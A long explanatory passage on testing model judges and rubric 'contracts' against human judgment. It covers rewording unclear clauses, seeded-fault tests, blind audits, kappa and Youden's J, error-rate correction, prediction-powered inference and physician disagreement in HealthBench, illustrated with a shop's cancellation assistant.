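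Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges in the results below. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Rank correlation measures the judges' agreement with people on SummEval and USR, and an accuracy score (macro F1) measures it on HealthBench.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Same change, compared with rewriting random clauses | Change in agreement with people |
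|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, the procedure increased agreement among the judges, as intended. Alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, and rewriting random clauses achieved almost none of this gain, so disagreement seems to be a useful sign of where judges read a clause differently. The judges' agreement with the human experts didn't detectably change, though the 95% interval for that change (−0.037 to 0.021) allows for a small gain or loss. Results on the other two datasets didn't meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance for an effect.

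The shop's clause against pressing a member to stay shows how judges can agree more without being right more often. Suppose the clause didn't say whether a factual sentence about pausing the membership counts as pressure, and the judges split three to two. A model asked to clarify the clause might write that any mention of an alternative counts, and all five judges would then reject the sentence. If the shop's staff think the sentence is helpful, all five judges are now wrong, though some were right before. The model could just as easily have chosen the other reading, since it couldn't have determined from the judges' verdicts which was right.

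On all three datasets, rewriting random clauses gave slightly better agreement with people than rewriting the disputed ones, although chance could explain each difference. The null results are harder to interpret, partly because the five rewritten criteria in HealthBench applied to only 15% of the responses, so even a strong effect on those would have been hard to see in the total. Han and Kim also note that the rewriting model came from the same family as three of the five judges, and that each clause had only one rewrite. Rewriting in several rounds might work better, but it would still lack information about what people meant.

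### Clauses that attract disagreement

An experiment in *Autorubric* suggests which kinds of clause lead model judges to disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each applied 931 yes/no criteria to reports from three AI research assistants, and they disagreed in 21.5% of the 2,793 pairs of verdicts. *Autorubric* then sorted the criteria into types by keywords in their text, so one criterion could belong to several types.

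| Type of clause | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Mentions something | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explains something | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Compares things | 597 | 19.8% |
| Lists things | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

Clauses on critical analysis, such as whether a report assesses the limits of a method, caused more disagreement than average, which is unsurprising because judges can differ on how much assessment is enough. The figure for quantitative clauses looks odd, because a number should make a clause clearer, but it comes from only ten criteria applied to three systems. The low figure for lists comes from nine criteria.

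The researchers point out that sorting clauses this way doesn't show that rewriting them would help. The disagreements mostly went in one direction. In 452 of the 600 cases, Gemini passed the response and Claude failed it. If the two judges had been guessing at unclear clauses, we would expect a more even split. Gemini seems to have been more lenient in general, and a clearer definition of critical analysis might leave much of that difference in place.

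Another experiment in *Autorubric* has a criterion that does seem poorly worded. Students had to explain the pattern in the energy needed to remove electrons from silicon atoms, and the criterion gave credit for partially explaining a certain relationship. Gemini matched the human grader on only five of 32 answers. A separate criterion covered full explanations, and the graders may have used the partial one only when an answer missed the full one. The partial criterion's name doesn't include that condition. If that caused the errors, the wording "explains part of the relationship but not all of it" might have prevented many of them.

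### One question in nine wordings

Rewording can also change a verdict when it shouldn't. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this on insurance disputes, after some American scholars and a federal judge had suggested asking language models about the ordinary meaning of legal terms. In one real case, a child was hurt on a trampoline that a contractor had installed in the ground, and the court had to decide whether installing it counted as the "landscaping" work his insurance covered.

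The researchers asked 15 models about each of 138 such scenarios in nine ways. Different versions asked whether the person was covered, whether he was not covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two options was right. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a consistent judge would reach the same conclusion every time.

In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model reached both conclusions across the nine versions. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but it reached the same conclusion in all nine versions for only five scenarios. In another 63 scenarios, its conclusion in one version differed from the other eight.

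Much of this probably had little to do with insurance. On the plain yes/no question, six of the models gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 scenarios. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model's answers across the nine versions split five to four in 129 scenarios. A model that always answered "yes" or chose the first option would produce the same split, because those answers mean "covered" in five of the versions and "not covered" in the other four.

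These results don't show that the scenarios were borderline, because an inconsistent judge can give contradictory verdicts even in a clear case. A contract author can still use the test by giving a judge the same clause in two equivalent forms. If the verdict changes, the problem is the judge's inconsistency, and refining the definition of "landscaping" further won't fix it.

The models were also fairly old, and none was a reasoning model, so current judges are likely to be steadier, though they may still have the problem. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim had two recent small models grade a response that contained only a follow-up question, and both passed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the response should fail, then marked the criterion as met.

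### Rewording that helps

Rewording works best when somebody already knows the right verdict but the clause fails to convey it. The participant who didn't want Nike extracted from "#Nike" could have written "ignore anything that appears only as a hashtag", and a new check could then have matched the grades. The same applies to the shop's instruction about pausing a membership. In both cases, the important step is deciding the verdict, which the new wording then conveys to the judge.

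A rule's author can also say what should happen when a clause doesn't apply. Changing "discourage" to "do not promote" in a rule about torture removed a lot of disagreement because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. If the author wants to require discouraging torture, a condition such as "if the user asks about torture" would keep that requirement and still exempt unrelated responses, such as recipes.

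Negative clauses are also worth rewriting. "The message confirms the cancellation" is safer than "the message does not fail to confirm the cancellation". Similarly, a judge that chooses between the labels "asks a question" and "asks no question" doesn't have to work out whether "yes" means a pass. The errors on negated questions suggest that these changes would help, but neither study tested them.

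The evidence on examples is mixed. Han and Kim cite one study in which representative examples and added context tended to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it. In another, concrete examples helped, but elaborations written by a language model hurt. In their own experiment, examples weren't enough to make judges agree. Randomly chosen clauses received examples more often than disputed ones (16 times versus 12), and agreement on SummEval hardly changed. An example probably helps most when a person has chosen it to show the boundary between passing and failing, but the examples in this experiment were responses on which all the judges already agreed.

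When people want different things in a case, such as the 30-day reply, rewording can't settle it until someone with the authority to choose has done so. A model that clarifies the clause on its own makes that choice by accident. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

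## How is a contract tested against human judgment?

The surest way to test a contract is to compare its verdicts with those of people who know the intended standard. Collecting their labels takes time, so it makes sense to fix the contract's obvious faults first by testing it on responses whose correct verdict nobody would dispute.

### Good and broken responses

In a seeded test, a developer adds a fault to a good response and checks that the contract rejects the altered version. For the membership cancellation, the developer could copy a good reply and move the end date by one day, then make other copies with a missing bracket, an invented link or a plea to reconsider. Each copy should have only one fault, because a reply with both a wrong date and broken JSON fails on the JSON and doesn't test the date check. The contract should also pass the original and several good replies that are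 worded differently.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) studied language models that judge Python programs, using hidden tests to establish which programs were correct. Before the study, Gozel checked the hidden tests by writing 16 deliberately broken programs, with faults such as precomputed answers and suppressed errors. The tests caught 15 of them, and the reference solutions passed. The check also showed that the tests for one task didn't cover error handling, and Gozel then fixed that gap.

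The faulty program that passed the tests sorted its input list in place, which changed the caller's list. One test was meant to catch this fault, but its example list was already in order, so sorting it changed nothing.

### Tracing each check to the task

Seeded faults show whether a contract is too loose. To check whether it was too strict, Gozel tried to trace every hidden test to a sentence in the task. Two tests in the final runs had no such sentence, which Gozel noticed only afterwards. One required an error for certain kinds of input. The other was the test against changing the caller's list. Since the task didn't prohibit that change, the program that went undetected may not have been broken.

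To measure the damage, Gozel reran each hidden test on all 1,642 programs from the study. Removing the two tests didn't change how many wrong programs had received high scores, but in one run it lowered the programs' average score on the hidden tests from 0.68 to 0.52. The test on the caller's list had inflated the average by passing every program.

Gozel therefore recommends counting a hidden test only if it is "reachable", meaning that some known wrong program passes every visible test but fails that one. Twelve of the 13 hidden tests were reachable. A contract author can check each clause in a similar way by writing a response that fails only that clause. If nobody can think of one, the clause is probably redundant.

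For the shop, tracing means labeling each clause with its source, such as a line in the returns policy or the conversation with the invented page. If a clause has no source, the author should delete it or add the requirement to the assistant's instructions.

Developers can also test a model judge by having it do the task itself. One of Gozel's tasks was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave full marks to a program that also wrongly merged 1–2 with 3–4, and cited the faulty line as a reason. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs got high scores although they failed the hidden tests. When asked to write the program, Opus succeeded in one of three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three, and when it was the judge, only four of 96 programs got undeserved high scores. Three attempts are very few, but they cost pennies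 and pointed to the better judge for this task.

The study covered only four short programming tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. However, others can check the results using the published data. A seeded test also can't provide an error rate. Missing one of 16 broken programs doesn't mean the tests miss 6% of real faults, because Gozel chose the faults. To learn how often a contract is wrong on ordinary responses, a developer needs people to label a sample of them.

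### A blind audit

Suppose the assistant has replied to 1,000 cancellation requests and 730 of the replies passed the contract. The shop can audit the verdicts in five steps.

1. Draw a random sample from the passes and another from the fails, say 100 of each, since each group can reveal only one kind of error.
2. Hide the verdicts and shuffle the 200 replies. A person who has read "fail: puts pressure on the customer" will look for pressure and may well find some. The person who audited the Portuguese formatting checks also worked without seeing the verdicts.
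3. Have staff label each reply as one that should or should not have reached the customer. They need the billing record to do this. They should judge by the intended standard and not go through the clauses, or they will miss whatever the clauses miss. They can set aside replies that have no single correct label.
4. Compare the labels with the verdicts.
5. Inspect every disagreement and decide whether the check, the clause or the label is wrong.

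The last step matters because each cause has a different remedy. Here are four disagreements that such an audit might find.

| Reply | Contract | Staff | What is wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right end date as "2026-3-24" | Fail | Pass | The check expects "2026-03-24" | Convert dates before comparing them |
| Confirms the cancellation and mentions that members can also pause | Fail | Pass | The clause doesn't specify whether this is pressure | Reword the clause |
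| Greets the customer by another customer's name | Pass | Fail | No clause covers names | Add a clause |
| Gives 31 March as the end date | Fail | Pass | The label, because the staff member didn't open the billing record | Correct the label |

Rechecking only the disagreements makes a contract look better than it is. Every label the staff correct in this step turns a disagreement into an agreement, while replies that both the contract and the staff got wrong go unnoticed. The shop should also recheck some of the agreements and record how often the labels matched before anyone corrected them.

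### From the sample to error rates

Suppose the audit finds that about 1.4% of the passes are bad and 29.6% of the fails are good. Applying these shares to all 730 passes and 270 fails gives an estimate of about 10 bad replies that passed and 80 good replies that failed.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract passes | 720 | 10 | 730 |
| Contract fails | 80 | 190 | 270 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

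About 80% of the replies are good, although the contract passed only 73%. It passed 10 of the 200 bad replies, a false-pass rate of 5%, and failed 80 of the 800 good replies, a false-fail rate of 10%. These rates differ a lot from the share of passes that were bad replies (1.4%) and the share of fails that were good replies (29.6%).

A developer who skips the scaling step gets the wrong rates. The sample contains about 99 good replies that passed and 30 good replies that failed, so the unscaled false-fail rate is 30 out of 129, or 23%. The true rate is less than half of that, because fails make up half of the sample but only 27% of all replies.

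### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The contract and the staff agree on 720 + 190 = 910 of the 1,000 replies, so their percent agreement is 91%. Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it can be high even for a useless contract. If the staff judge 95% of the replies to be good, a contract that passes every reply agrees with them 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

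κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its own pass rate but gave verdicts independently of the other. Here the contract passes 73% and the staff pass 80%, so

chance agreement = 0.73 × 0.80 + 0.27 × 0.20 = 0.638

κ = (0.91 − 0.638) ÷ (1 − 0.638) ≈ 0.75

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, so the contract that passes everything scores 0.

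But kappa also depends on the proportion of replies that are good. Suppose the assistant improves until 95% of its replies are good, and the contract keeps its 5% and 10% error rates. Agreement is then about 90%, compared with 95% for the contract that passes everything, and kappa falls to 0.45. The contract still distinguishes good replies from bad ones as well as it did before, and Youden's index, J, is 0.85 in both cases.

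In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) therefore favours J as a measure of a judge's quality and asks researchers to also report the two error rates it is calculated from.

### Correcting a pass rate

Once the shop knows the error rates, it can estimate the share of good replies from the contract's pass rate alone. A pass rate follows the same formula as the average reward in training. If the true share of good replies is t,

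observed pass rate = false-pass rate + t × J

Solving for t gives

t = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) ÷ J

For the 1,000 replies,

t = (0.73 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.68 ÷ 0.85 = 0.80

This matches the count in the table. If the contract passes 69% of the replies the following month, the estimate is 0.64 ÷ 0.85, or about 75%, and it requires no new labels.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also show that an uncorrected pass rate is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. With a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%, the uncorrected rate is too high when fewer than 75% of responses are good and too low when more than 75% are. For the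 shop's contract, that threshold is one-third.

### A second model needs its own error rates

The shop now tries a second model whose replies are just as good, with 80% meeting the intended standard. However, this model likes to mention that members can pause, and the judge often mistakes that for pressure. Its false-fail rate is therefore 20%, while its false-pass rate is still 5%. The contract passes

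0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.65

of its replies, so the second model seems to be 8 percentage points worse than the first. Correcting its score with the first model's error rates gives 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or about 71%, which widens the gap to more than 9 points. With its own error rates, the estimate is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80, and the gap disappears.

Fiedler found a much larger distortion in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. These questions have known answers, so each model's true accuracy could be calculated. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, when Mistral Large was the judge.

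| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction put the better model far behind, and its interval excluded the true value. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so one set of error rates couldn't fit both. The formula also divides by J, which magnifies any error in the rates when J is small. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful.

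Checking that J looks similar for both models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. On mathematics questions, the judge's J didn't differ clearly between the two models, and their true accuracies were almost equal. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded a tie. Fiedler advises researchers to make weaker claims when the judge is this poor, instead of searching for a formula that gives a more appealing answer.

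### Sampling error

If 1.4% of all passes are bad, an audit of 100 passes will usually find zero to three bad replies. About a quarter of the time it will find none, and the shop would estimate a false-pass rate of 0. If it found three, the shop would estimate about 10%. The true rate is 5%, so the shop shouldn't put much weight on a false-pass rate from an audit of this size.

The estimated share of good replies is more reliable. With an audit of 100 passes and 100 fails, its 95% margin of error is about ±3.5 percentage points, including chance variation in which replies were audited and which 1,000 requests came in. If the shop ignored the contract and had staff label 200 random replies, the margin would be ±5.5 points. The audit's margin is smaller partly because half of its labels go to fails, where the contract's verdicts are less reliable.

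Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many cheap predictions. Suppose staff label a random sample of replies, and the contract gives verdicts on those and on a larger set without labels. The estimate is

staff pass rate on the labelled set + λ × (contract's pass rate on the unlabelled set − contract's pass rate on the labelled set)

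The original method sets λ to 1. If staff pass 80% of the labelled replies and the contract passes 73% of them, the contract's pass rate is 7 points too low. If the contract passes 69% of the unlabelled replies, the estimate is 69% plus 7 points, or 76%.

Bad predictions could make these intervals wider than those from labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) solves this by using the data to choose λ, the weight given to the predictions, so that poor predictions have little effect. At λ = 0, the estimate is the staff's pass rate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the method to language-model evaluation and notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased.

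*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with the correction based on error rates. It proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples when the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same source. The next table applies the paper's variance formulas to the shop, with 200 random labelled replies and 1,000 unlabelled ones.

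| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±5.5 |
| Correction from error rates | ±5.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±4.9 |
| PPI++, best λ (about 0.58) | ±4.0 |

Without the contract's verdicts, the staff would have to label about 390 replies to match the precision that PPI++ reaches with 200, so the verdicts save them about 190 labels. But the correction from error rates gives an estimate no more precise than the 200 labels alone, even though the contract's errors are fairly rare.

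Lee and colleagues worked out when that correction is more precise than labels alone, assuming an unlimited number of unlabelled responses. If the two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%. If both are 10%, the true share of good responses must also be between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

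They still prefer the correction because it works when the labelled set has a different share of good responses. Developers often collect difficult replies for labelling. Suppose only half of the shop's labelled replies are good. The contract would pass 47.5% of them, which is 2.5 points too low. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would add 2.5 points to the 73% pass rate on ordinary replies and give an estimate of 75.5% instead of 80%. The correction would still give 80% if the error rates were the same on difficult and ordinary replies, but that is doubtful because a judge may well make more mistakes on difficult ones. If the labelled replies are sampled at random, the problem doesn't arise and PPI++ is the better choice.

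*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the error-rate correction usually has two stages, in which researchers first estimate the judge's error rates and then adjust the score. A mistake in the first stage carries over to the second. Whichever method the shop uses, it should therefore publish an interval that includes the uncertainty from the labels, because an interval based only on the 1,000 verdicts would be narrow and centred on the wrong number.

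### Revising the contract with labelled errors

The labels can also be used to improve the contract. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates this for checks written in Python. A language model writes several sets of checks, and a program compares their verdicts with the labels. The model then receives examples of false passes and false fails, looks for the loopholes and overly strict rules that caused them, and proposes changes. After 20 rounds, the program keeps the best set, which never had more than six checks.

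The results use F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. GPT-5.4 wrote checks for a benchmark of function calls, and after it revised them, their score on responses from GPT-4.1 rose from 30.1 to 85.1. On responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to the same tasks, the revised checks scored 49.7, the same as the first draft. A set of checks that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for instruction-following carried over better, scoring 81.5 on one model's responses and 79.5 on the other's.

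The 85.1 is probably too high, because the program chose the final checks by their score on the same labelled responses that produced that figure. Part of the drop to 49.7 may come from fitting the checks too closely to those responses, rather than from differences between the two models. The shop can avoid this by setting aside some of its labels, for instance by revising the contract with 120 of the 200 and testing it on the other 80. If it then uses those 80 to make further changes, it will need new labels for the next test.

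### When calibration expires

An audit measures the error rates of a particular contract on a particular set of replies. Those rates may no longer hold if the contract or the replies change, but not every change requires new labels.

| What changes | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Run the new judge on the replies that staff have already labelled |
| The intended standard | Relabel the replies that the change affects |
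| The assistant's model or prompt | Label a sample of the new replies |
| The kinds of request that customers send | Label a sample of replies to the new requests |

A judge's prompt can change without the developer editing it. Gozel audited the judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and rechecked them on the day of submission. One framework, DeepEval, had just released an update that reworded three prompts, including removing the phrase "otherwise I WILL DIE" from two of them. These edits may have had little effect on verdicts, but a developer would have to run the new version on labelled responses to find out. Recording the judge's version with each audit makes such changes easy to spot.

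New models are a bigger problem because they make different mistakes. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), language models judged solutions without a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while a strong model's wrong solution often follows consistently from one early mistake.

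Harder questions mostly raise the other error rate, the share of correct solutions that a judge rejects. In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that this rate was 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. Judges often work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer is more likely to be wrong.

Old error rates can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the shop upgrades the assistant, and 80% of its replies are still good, but the bad ones are more convincing, so the false-pass rate rises from 5% to 40%. If the contract still passes 90% of good replies, it now passes 0.72 + 0.08 = 80% of all replies. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives (0.80 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 88%, so the shop would report an 8-point improvement even though the share of good replies hadn't changed.

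Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than one model as it improved, so Gupta and Joshi treat it as only a hypothesis that checks with a reference answer deteriorate in the same way during training. The shop's date check compares the reply with the billing record, so it will probably catch a wrong date from a strong model as reliably as one from a weak model. The judge that looks for pressure has no such record. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training.

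## What should be done when human judges disagree?

In an audit, the shop's staff can set aside replies that have no single correct label. But the program still has to send or block each one, and a test report has to count it in some way. What to do with a disputed reply depends on why people disagree about it. Some of the most detailed evidence about such disagreements comes from medicine.

### The physicians behind HealthBench

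OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well language models respond in conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria, and each is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a response shouldn't do. A model grader decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

Suppose a user describes chest pain. One criterion gives 10 points for advising emergency care, another gives 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and a third subtracts 8 for suggesting a wait until morning. A response that recommends emergency care but adds that waiting until tomorrow would also be fine scores (10 − 8) ÷ 15, or about 0.13. If the grader misses the bad advice, the score is 0.67.

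Because a single verdict can matter this much, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts to check the grader. These cover 34 criteria, called the consensus criteria. Each verdict records whether one physician thought a response met a criterion, without regard to points. A case is one response to a particular conversation, paired with one criterion.

GPT-4.1, used as the grader, scored a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.709 against physicians' labels. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. This supports using the grader, but the disagreement among physicians is a reason to have less confidence in the labels.

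### What the physicians disagreed about

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Two physicians giving random verdicts at the overall pass rate of 77% would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians' agreement is clearly better than chance, but kappa is only about 0.36.

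Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the variation by fitting a model in which each verdict is the sum of an average, a physician effect, a criterion effect and a remainder.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder, specific to the case | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Physicians differ little in general strictness. A variance of 0.0043 means a standard deviation of about 0.066, so a physician who is one standard deviation more lenient than average passes only about 7 percentage points more cases. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points. Replacing a team's harshest grader will therefore probably not end disagreement.

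The criterion being judged explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. It has more influence on whether a response passes, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Disagreement is spread over nearly all the criteria, with rates ranging from 19% for those on hedging to 30% for those on seeking context.

Physicians disagreed more often on cases whose criteria were more normative, meaning that they called for value judgments. Three language models had classified parts of the criteria as factual, procedural or normative. In the fitted statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in normative content would raise a disagreement rate of 22.5% to about 26%. But even with the length of the criterion and of the response included, the statistical model explained only 1.2% of the variation. The language models' estimates of normative content also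 ranged from 71% to 91%, so the finding is weak support for rewriting criteria to sound more factual.

Only part of the 81.8% is noise, because the model has no term for how good a response is. When both physicians pass a good response and both fail a bad one, that difference also goes into the remainder. For yes/no verdicts, the variance between two judges of the same case is half their disagreement rate, or about 0.11 here. The remainder is 0.148, so roughly a quarter of it is variation on which the physicians agree.

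Nobody knows how much of the rest reflects lasting differences of opinion. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't distinguish a lasting disagreement between two physicians from a split that arose because one of them might answer differently next week. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who reviewed a slide with abnormal cells a second time repeated their first verdict only 53% of the time. If HealthBench physicians are similar, some splits are due more to chance than to lasting disagreement.

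### Middling responses

Physicians agreed more about very good and very bad responses than about those in between. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the average pass rate, and their fitted curve of disagreement against quality is an upside-down U. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases where the pass rate was below 50%, but on only 1.9% where it was above 94%.

Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose each of two physicians passes a response with probability p, independently of the other. One passes it and the other fails it with probability

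2 × p × (1 − p)

If two physicians each independently pass a response with probability p, they disagree 50% of the time when p is 0.5 and 9.5% of the time when p is 0.95. Disagreement would therefore peak at pass rates near 50% even if the physicians judged at random, because few splits are possible when the average pass rate is near 100%.

To reduce this effect, the researchers repeated the analysis with a quality measure that left out the verdicts it was meant to explain. The share of the variation that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. Part of the relationship seems to be real, although the new measure still has some overlap because it draws on other verdicts about responses to the same prompt. So a response of middling quality is more likely to be disputed, but its quality is a weak predictor of whether a particular pair of physicians will disagree.

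### Missing context and medical uncertainty

In a separate consensus process, physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contain. Uncertainty is reducible if more information would remove it, for example when a user hasn't mentioned a medication they take. It is irreducible if medicine has no firm answer.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split on |
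|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split are the share of cases with a split divided by the share without one. These odds are 0.28 ÷ 0.72, or 0.389, for prompts with reducible uncertainty and 0.152 for prompts without it. Borgohain and Mariathas report an odds ratio of 2.55, with a 95% interval of 2.13 to 3.06. The ratio for irreducible uncertainty was 1.01, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.25, which is consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

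This result is surprising, because experts seem most likely to disagree about hard medical questions. One explanation is that physicians may all want the response to an open question to admit that the evidence is mixed, and they can easily see whether it does. When a user leaves out something important, each physician has to imagine the missing detail, and they may imagine different patients.

Reducible uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, which Borgohain and Mariathas take as a sign that most of the disagreement would remain with better prompts. That figure measures how well the label predicts disagreement in individual cases, and it may understate the practical gain. If physicians had split on 13.2% of the cases with reducible uncertainty too, the number of splits in the table would fall by nearly a third, from about 1,640 to 1,130. This is the best case because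 it assumes that missing information caused the whole difference. Nobody added the information and asked the physicians again, and the labelled groups may differ in other ways.

### When both verdicts are reasonable

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons a task may have no single right answer: ambiguity, where an instruction lacks the context needed to infer what the speaker meant, and vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. More context can resolve ambiguity but won't define a vague concept.

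In such cases one person may find both verdicts reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks hide it by making each rater pick one verdict, which is known as forced choice. The alternative is to ask each rater to select every verdict they find reasonable. These selections form the rater's response set.

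Suppose ten staff members judge the reply "You have 30 days from the date of purchase". Three think only a pass is reasonable, one thinks only a fail is, and six would accept either. If those six have to choose, they choose "fail" to be safe. The shop runs two model judges ten times each on the same reply.

| | Only pass | Only fail | Either | Forced choice | Find a pass reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
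| Staff | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 pass, 7 fail | 9 of 10 |
| Judge A | 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 pass, 1 fail | 9 of 10 |
| Judge B | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 pass, 7 fail | 3 of 10 |

Forced choice makes Judge B look perfect and Judge A look hopeless, even though Judge A has exactly the same opinion of the reply as the staff do and differs only in choosing "pass" when in doubt. If the shop wants to send every reply that at least 80% of its staff find acceptable, picking a judge by forced choice would give it the wrong one, because Judge A would correctly send this reply and Judge B would block it.

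The forced votes can't reveal the mistake. Three passes and seven fails could come from the staff in the table, or from seven people who are certain the reply is bad. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, unless the task is fully specified, infinitely many patterns of response sets fit the same forced votes.

In a comparison of ways to choose among nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as whether a summary is fluent or consistent with its source, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen by agreement on response sets. The models also differed widely in how often they would accept a second verdict. On the fluency of news summaries, one model would also have accepted the positive verdict in about 10% of the cases where it had chosen the negative one, and another in about 53%.

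However, the existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people who chose a negative verdict would also have accepted a positive one. They tried different rates, and the size of the loss depends on the rate. When they assumed that people rarely found both verdicts reasonable, some forced-choice measures that compare all the votes, instead of just the winning verdict, did nearly as well.

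In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items was enough to recover most of the remedy's benefit, so there is no need to relabel everything. Specifying the task fully is even easier, either by defining a "maybe" option or by telling raters what to do when both verdicts seem reasonable. In the example, Judge A and the staff would give the same votes if both followed the rule "If in doubt, fail".

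### What to do with a split

Suppose five staff members judge the 30-day reply, and three would send it while two would not. The shop has several options.

| Option | What happens to the 30-day reply | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Supply missing context | Staff see that an earlier message had already mentioned the 30 days, and judge again | Staff time, and the split may remain |
| Take the majority | It passes | The two objections |
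| Keep the votes | The record shows three for and two against | A decision on whether to send it |
| Add an "undecided" verdict | The record shows that it is disputed | A decision, and the balance of opinion |
| Escalate | The manager decides | Time and money |

Raters should first get more context, because it can turn a disputed case into a clear one. In the table, the customer has already heard about the 30 days and is asking for the actual date, so the three who accepted the reply may change their minds. But raters should get only the information that the assistant had, or could have looked up or asked for. If staff learn from a later email that the customer had lost her receipt, they may fail a reply for ignoring something the assistant couldn't have known. Context also has a limited effect on real disagreement. When Malaviya and colleagues showed it to human evaluators, agreement rose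 by only a few points.

A majority vote gives a clear verdict but needs at least three voters. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, so nearly every split was a tie. Han and Kim scored their model judges on HealthBench against the physician majority and excluded ties, which removed every two-physician case where the physicians disagreed. The resulting score measures how well a judge does on the easier cases.

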